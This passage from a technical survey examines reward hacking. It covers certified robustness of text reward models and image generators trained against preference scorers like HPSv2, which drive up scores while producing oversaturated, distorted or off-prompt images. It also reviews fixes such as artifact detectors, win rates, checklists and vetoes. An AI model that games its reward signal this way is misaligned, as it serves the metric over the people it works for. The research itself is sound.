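where $P$ projects onto the directions and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. At $\alpha=1$, moving an answer's features along one of those directions no longer changes its score. This is much cheaper than adversarial training, but it requires examples of each exploit in advance. It could also remove useful information if, for example, the direction for padding overlaps with the one for a complete answer.

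### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

These repairs had little effect on reward models' ordinary accuracy, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.7 percentage points for REFORM to a gain of 0.9 for the hardened 8-billion-parameter model. The effect on image metrics varied much more. LipSim matched human judgments about ten points less often than DreamSim did, while robust CLIP matched them about three points more often than ordinary CLIP.

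Mild training alone doesn't seem to explain why accuracy fell so little. Tamber and colleagues trained on single edits and tested with hundreds, but stronger training also lowered accuracy only slightly. At the highest strength, training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of those swaps to 42.0%, while accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.8%. Fluent swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time.

R-LPIPS and the hardened reward models both improved more against the attacks their designers trained them to resist than against some later or different ones. Robust CLIP held up better, partly because its training attacks and its tests both made small changes to pixel values. Character edits, word swaps and inserted sentences have no common measure of size, so a developer can't cover them all by training on larger edits of one kind.

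### Guarantees for text scores

A certificate such as LipSim's needs a set of changes that shouldn't affect the score. For images, this can be every change up to a certain size in pixel values. For text, the set shouldn't include every one-word change, because a reward model guaranteed to ignore those would also ignore an added "not".

Randomized smoothing has a related problem. It works like the median smoothing used for image metrics, but takes the most frequent result instead of the median. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, this averaging limits how quickly the result can change, much as LipSim's layers do. When a model chooses between two options and picks one with probability $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no change shorter than

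$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the choice, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.64. The proof works for almost any model, but the input has to be a list of numbers to which noise can be added. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise and calls finding a suitable replacement an open problem.

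Some researchers have used random word substitutions instead. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022), the closest result to a certified reward model, smooths a search ranking model this way and certifies that permitted substitutions can't move a document into the top $K$ results from outside them. This guarantees against one kind of false high score. *CluCERT* (2025) uses synonyms to certify that a language model's prediction stays the same.

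Such a guarantee can cover a huge number of texts and still be narrow. If each word in a 200-word answer has four permitted substitutes, there are more than $10^{22}$ ways to replace exactly ten words. The resulting texts are all close variants of one answer, but a policy can also write a completely different answer, add a paragraph or turn the answer into a list.

No published method appears to certify a text reward model's scores against changes to the answer itself. The certificate from Ono and colleagues covers changes to the model's output weights, and it follows from the smoothing formula if the noise is added to those weights instead of the text. Let $A$ be an answer's score relative to the group average and $D$ the distance between its features and the group's average features. The noise preserves the sign of $A$ with probability $p=\Phi(|A|/(\sigma D))$, so the formula gives a certified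 radius of $R=|A|/D$.

This radius is exact for the output layer but can be too large for the whole model. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a linear approximation, allowing every parameter to change can only make the radius smaller. The output-layer radius is still useful for identifying fragile judgments. Its rank correlation with how often a judgment survived random noise was 0.72 when the noise affected the whole reward model and 0.67 when it affected the internal representation of the input text.

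Other theoretical guarantees rely on assumptions about true quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) favors policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change. Its proof assumes that the learned reward is smooth and that true reward can't change faster than a fixed rate as the output changes. The proof applies only if a reward model and its task meet these conditions, so it doesn't certify any particular reward model's scores.

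Pathmanathan and Huang suggest seeking guarantees on a model's internal representations, which could cover many phrasings of an answer at once. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova had done something similar for image metrics, but could only estimate how their limit on internal features translated to pixels. For text, the developer would also have to work out which answers fall within the limit and whether they all deserve nearly the same score.

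## 2023 to 2026: Image generators trained against learned preference scores

The reward model for a text-to-image generator scores images, as a perceptual metric does, and developers optimize the generator against it as they would optimize a language model against a reward model for text. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, guided by a written prompt.

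### PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward

The scorers are trained on human choices between images made from the same prompt. PickScore and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) are CLIP models fine-tuned on those choices, while ImageReward is built on BLIP, another image-text model. Each takes a prompt and an image and returns a single score, like a no-reference quality metric that also depends on the prompt.

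Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, introduced a successor to HPSv2 and measured how often each scorer agrees with human choices.

| Scorer | Underlying network | Comparisons in its dataset | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy on HPSv3's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
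| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL 7B | 1.17 million | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The older scorers learned mostly from images from older generators. HPSv3's test set includes real photographs and images from newer generators, and HPSv2 is 18 points less accurate on it than on its own test set.

### Sampling images, or following the scorer's gradient

Reinforcement learning works here as it does for text, using only the scores of sampled images. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used the scorer's gradient as well. Their method, DRaFT, treats the finished image $x_\theta$ as a function of the generator's weights $\theta$ and applies the chain rule:

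$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_\theta)=\Big(\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{T}\nabla_x r(x_\theta)$$

A white-box attack on a metric uses the same gradient, $\nabla_x r$. An attacker applies it directly to the pixels, whereas DRaFT passes it back through the denoising steps to update the generator's weights. This limits the noise patterns the generator can add, and the same weights have to work for every prompt. DRaFT is therefore more like the universal patterns that raised no-reference scores than an attack on a single image. Clark and colleagues also used DRaFT to make a generator produce adversarial examples.

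Using the names of 45 common animals as prompts, DRaFT raised images' scores from an aesthetic rating model more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did. The images improved at first, but eventually the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. Training on the HPSv2 preference score made images more colorful and less photorealistic. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reported a year later that overoptimized generators also produced oversaturated images that lacked variety.

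Some researchers suspected that these failures came from direct access to the preference score's gradient. Later experiments with reinforcement learning produced similar failures without that access, so slower optimization doesn't remove the problem. A KL penalty helps, but *GARDO* (2025) points out that it also discourages the generator from exploring images that the starting model wouldn't make.

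### Rising scores and collapsing images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open generator, by reinforcement learning with HPSv2 scores as the reward. The score kept rising, but at around step 160 image quality collapsed and colors became severely oversaturated. When they used UnifiedReward, a scorer built on a vision-language model, the images grew unnaturally dark instead. The flaw thus depended on the scorer, much as VMAF's tendency to score added contrast higher came from its particular components.

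In the published comparison, the generator trained on HPSv2 scored higher than the original on other learned scorers, with an average PickScore of 22.62 against 22.42 and an ImageReward score of 1.34 against 1.27. But its result on UniGenBench, a test of how well images follow their prompts, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Some of the increase in preference scores could reflect real improvement, since an image can look better while leaving out part of the prompt. Still, an ensemble of these scorers would have rated the change as an improvement, as ensembles of text reward models do when their members share an error.

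The failure also depends on what the reward is meant to measure. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro, which has 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions, on several rewards separately. One reward, HPSv2, represented aesthetic preference. Two others, an object detector and a fine-tuned vision-language model, checked whether the image matched the prompt. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated images with less accurate content, while training on either matching reward produced simple scenes centered on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores.

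GPT-4o then rated images from the finished generators. The table shows results for the larger version, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

HPSv2 alone improved aesthetics but reduced realism. Combining it with the detector improved all three ratings. HPSv2 and the detector measure different things, so the combination probably did better than an ensemble of similar scorers would have. The smaller generator improved on all three ratings even with HPSv2 alone. It started from much lower ratings, so it had more room to improve before the scorer's flaws mattered.

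The combination still did not fix distorted objects and bodies, which none of the rewards penalized. Under every reward, the generators drew misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

### A small scorer for artifacts

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one with visible artifacts and one without, to test which scorers could tell them apart. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The object detector gave equal scores in 143. MANIQA, which had the smallest average score increase in Antsiferova and colleagues' attacks on quality metrics, scored the flawed image higher in 122. Resistance to faint noise evidently does little to predict whether a metric will penalize an extra arm. ImageReward was the most accurate existing scorer, at 68%.

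Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. If the model assigns probabilities $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ to the two answers, the reward is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

The researchers changed only the wording of the question, starting with a short version and about 200 labeled images. At each round, a program collected images that the model misjudged under the current wording, had a language model explain the mistakes and rewrite the instruction, and kept the versions that best predicted the labels. The final instruction mentions faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate surrealism. With this instruction, the model was right on 80% of the pairs. The same team chose both the tuning images and the test pairs,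 so accuracy on other images could be lower.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 raised the larger generator's realism from 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.55 for the untrained generator. The images matched their prompts about as well as before, but aesthetics fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Adding ArtifactReward to both HPSv2 and the detector raised realism from 0.57 to 0.65 and lowered aesthetics from 0.68 to 0.59. The lower aesthetic ratings may be a correction, since the images had become less saturated.

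Most of the improvement in realism here came from a patch for a known fault. The patch took very few resources to build, but it was wrong on 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator trained for longer could learn to make the artifacts it misses. Netflix's cap on VMAF had the same limitation. GPT-4o supplied all the ratings, so people might see a smaller improvement.

### Win rates in place of scores

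Wang and colleagues blamed part of the collapse on how reinforcement learning uses the scores. For each prompt, the generator makes eight images, and training gives image $i$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the group. HPSv2 often gives similar images almost equal scores. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation then turns trivial differences into strong training signals, which the researchers call an "illusory advantage". Pref-GRPO replaces each score with a win rate, the share of the other seven images that a judge considers worse.

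This explanation is incomplete, because training also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. If eight scores are evenly spaced, converting them to win rates leaves every weight unchanged, however small the gaps were. The conversion does limit the influence of outliers, so one badly overrated image has less effect on the generator. An image that scores far above seven others whose scores differ only slightly gets a weight of about 2.6 from raw scores but only 1.5 from win rates. If a scorer consistently ranks darker images higher, training on win rates still rewards darkness.

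A control experiment kept UnifiedReward as the scorer and changed only the form of the reward. GenEval, in the last column, is another test of whether images match their prompts.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from a judge that compares two images | 69.5 | 70.5 |

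Replacing scores with win rates did help, since sample images showed much less darkening. But this change accounts for only 12% of Pref-GRPO's advantage over ordinary score training on UniGenBench and 26% on GenEval. The rest came with the new judge, UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that takes both images as input. Most of the measured gain is therefore due to a better judge, or to one that can compare images directly.

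The method needs 28 comparisons for each group of eight images, which raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. It tolerated noise well, as reversing a random 10% of the judge's decisions lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.5 to 67.9. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when a generator trains long enough to learn the judge's consistent biases.

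### More preference data and larger networks

HPSv3 tries to make the scorer itself more accurate. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the main part of its dataset, and training used only pairs with very high agreement. The scorer also predicts a range instead of a single value, so that ambiguous pairs have less influence.

Most of the improvement came from the larger network, although it may have needed the larger dataset to achieve it. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP network on the new data, its accuracy on their test set was 63.5%, slightly below that of PickScore and HPSv2, which were trained on older data. A 2-billion-parameter vision-language model reached 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version reached 76.3% with an ordinary loss and 76.9% with the range.

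Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to choose images but didn't train a generator on it. Their procedure picks the best of four generators for a prompt, then repeatedly adds noise to the best image so far, regenerates it several times and keeps the highest-scoring result. On 100 prompts, people preferred HPSv3's choices to ImageReward's 87% of the time. Selecting with PickScore gave oversaturated, sometimes incoherent pictures, so even this mild optimization exposed its weakness. HPSv3 passed this test, but gradient training or thousands of steps of reinforcement learning would be a much more thorough search for its errors.

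Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did train generators, in a larger experiment reported in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They fitted a scorer with 27 billion parameters to about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where people compare the outputs of AI models. They then used the scorer to train FLUX.2-dev, a more recent open generator, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the trained model's images with the original model's on 1,000 prompts. The best checkpoint won 50.7% of comparisons with the Arena scorer as the only reward, essentially a tie, and 46.1% with PickScore. In both cases the images increasingly left out things the prompt had asked for.

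More votes did help when the researchers combined the scorer with other rewards. Win rates were 53.7%, 60.7% and 61.1% with scorers trained on 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 votes, and 64.2% with the scorer trained on the full dataset. But even the 10,000-vote scorer did slightly better with those other rewards than the full-dataset scorer did alone.

### When adding scorers makes things worse

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo using a version of DRaFT and four scorers. On two sets of human comparisons, CLIP predicted 60% of choices correctly, an HPS scorer 73%, and two newer scorers, ICT and HP, about 88% each. The model still deteriorated severely when trained on weighted sums of the four scores.

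The researchers attributed this partly to prompts having different maximum scores. A plain subject may never score as high as an elaborate one, and a generator that must reach the same target on both can do so only by exploiting the scorer. So they made 50 images for each prompt in advance and kept those that no other image matched or beat on all four scores. Training moved the scores of new images toward those of this set. GPT-4o also checked samples for early signs of collapse. When it found them, the program dropped the weak scorer responsible and returned to an earlier checkpoint. Eventually only the ICT and HP scorers remained, and the program looked for higher targets among the generator's new images.

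Ten people compared the results on 300 prompts. They preferred the new method to the original generator 76.3% of the time, to training on HP alone 61.3%, and to training on a weighted sum of all four scorers 79.6%. The new method beat the weighted sum more often than it beat HP alone, which suggests that adding the weaker scorers did harm.

The effect of using separate targets is harder to distinguish from the effect of removing weak scorers. With precomputed targets alone, 34.1% of images scored higher than the original generator's on both ICT and HP. Adding the GPT-4o check raised this to 38.5%, and the final stage raised it to 48.0%. But the final stage trains directly on ICT and HP, so some of that last gain could be overoptimization.

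### Checklists and a veto on known exploits

Ban and colleagues also combined rewards, but theirs measured different things. A language model turned each training prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a requested object is present and has the right color. A vision-language model answered them for each image, and the share of "yes" answers became a second reward. Another checklist penalized unrequested additions, but only for prompts that did not allow for them.

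They then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring exploits. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made images photorealistic when the prompt specified another style. For these they built detectors, which can veto the preference reward. If $z$ is an image's preference score relative to the batch average and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault, the adjusted score is

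$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0).$$

An image with $z=2$ and garbled text gets 0, while a clean image with $z=0.5$ keeps its score, with no bonus for avoiding the fault. The table gives win rates against the original generator, as judged by Gemini.

| Training reward | With the Arena scorer | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and prompt checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% |
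| Also the checklist for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Also detectors, as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Also detectors, as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the generators in rows 3 and 4 | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the checklists. Training on the prompt checklist alone won only 36.6% of comparisons and washed out detail, so the checklists aren't simply a better scorer. Preference and checklist rewards each limited the other's failures. A published recipe that mainly adds up PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score won only 29.0%. Its components are much more alike than preference and checklist rewards are, although the recipe also differs in other ways.

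The veto worked far better than rewarding the generator for passing the detectors. Ban and colleagues explain that an added reward gives the generator a new target to exploit. The veto produced cleaner text, but the generator lost more often on other prompts and didn't improve overall. Averaging the two generators' weights recovered strengths of both, much as weight averaging combines reward models.

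These figures come from one training run per method, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 1,000 prompts. Blind human votes on Arena support the main result. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with the checklists and to 1,202 after weight averaging. The total 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The last 12 points are within the margin of error, so there is no clear evidence that the detectors and averaging helped beyond the checklists. The voters also come from the same site as the scorer's training data, so they may share the scorer's preferences more than other people would.

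### The missing test of a robust scorer

No published work appears to have trained an image generator on a preference scorer that was first adversarially trained, as robust CLIP was. Ban and colleagues came a little closer by slightly varying the colors of their scorer's training images and adding faint noise. But these changes were random rather than adversarial, and training a generator on that scorer alone still failed.

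*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses adversarial training in a different sense, training the scorer and the generator against each other. This is closer to retraining a reward model on the policy's latest outputs than to training on worst-case changes to an image. With PickScore, the method won 70% of comparisons on image quality, but some of PickScore's bias remained.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, considered a robust preference scorer impractical because it would need a larger network and more labeled data. They left the scorer unchanged and trained the generator on the lowest score near each image:

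$$\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\approx r\!\left(x-\rho\frac{\nabla_x r}{\lVert\nabla_x r\rVert}\right)\approx r(x)-\rho\lVert\nabla_x r\rVert$$

The method gives an image a high reward only if nearby images also score well. It computes the reward by subtracting $\rho$ times the length of the score's gradient from the score. With $\rho=1$, an image with a score of 0.32 and a gradient of length 0.05 gets a reward of 0.27, which is lower than the 0.29 for an image with a score of 0.30 and a gradient of length 0.01. The method also looks for small changes to the generator's weights that would lower the score.

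In the paper's example, ordinary training raised the HPS score while other scores and visible quality fell, and the new method improved all of them. During training on HPSv2, the scorer's sensitivity to small changes correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. PickScore and ImageReward are also imperfect substitutes for human judgments.

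Building a robust scorer may be easier than Kim and Sim suggest. PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP, and robust CLIP was adversarially trained without human labels and stayed mostly robust when fitted to human judgments. Someone could fit robust CLIP to PickScore's data and train a generator against the resulting scorer. This would probably remove exploits that depend on fine pixel patterns. It might reduce oversaturation much less, since oversaturation changes an image far more than the small perturbations used in adversarial training, and a scorer may reward it because people often prefer somewhat brighter colors.
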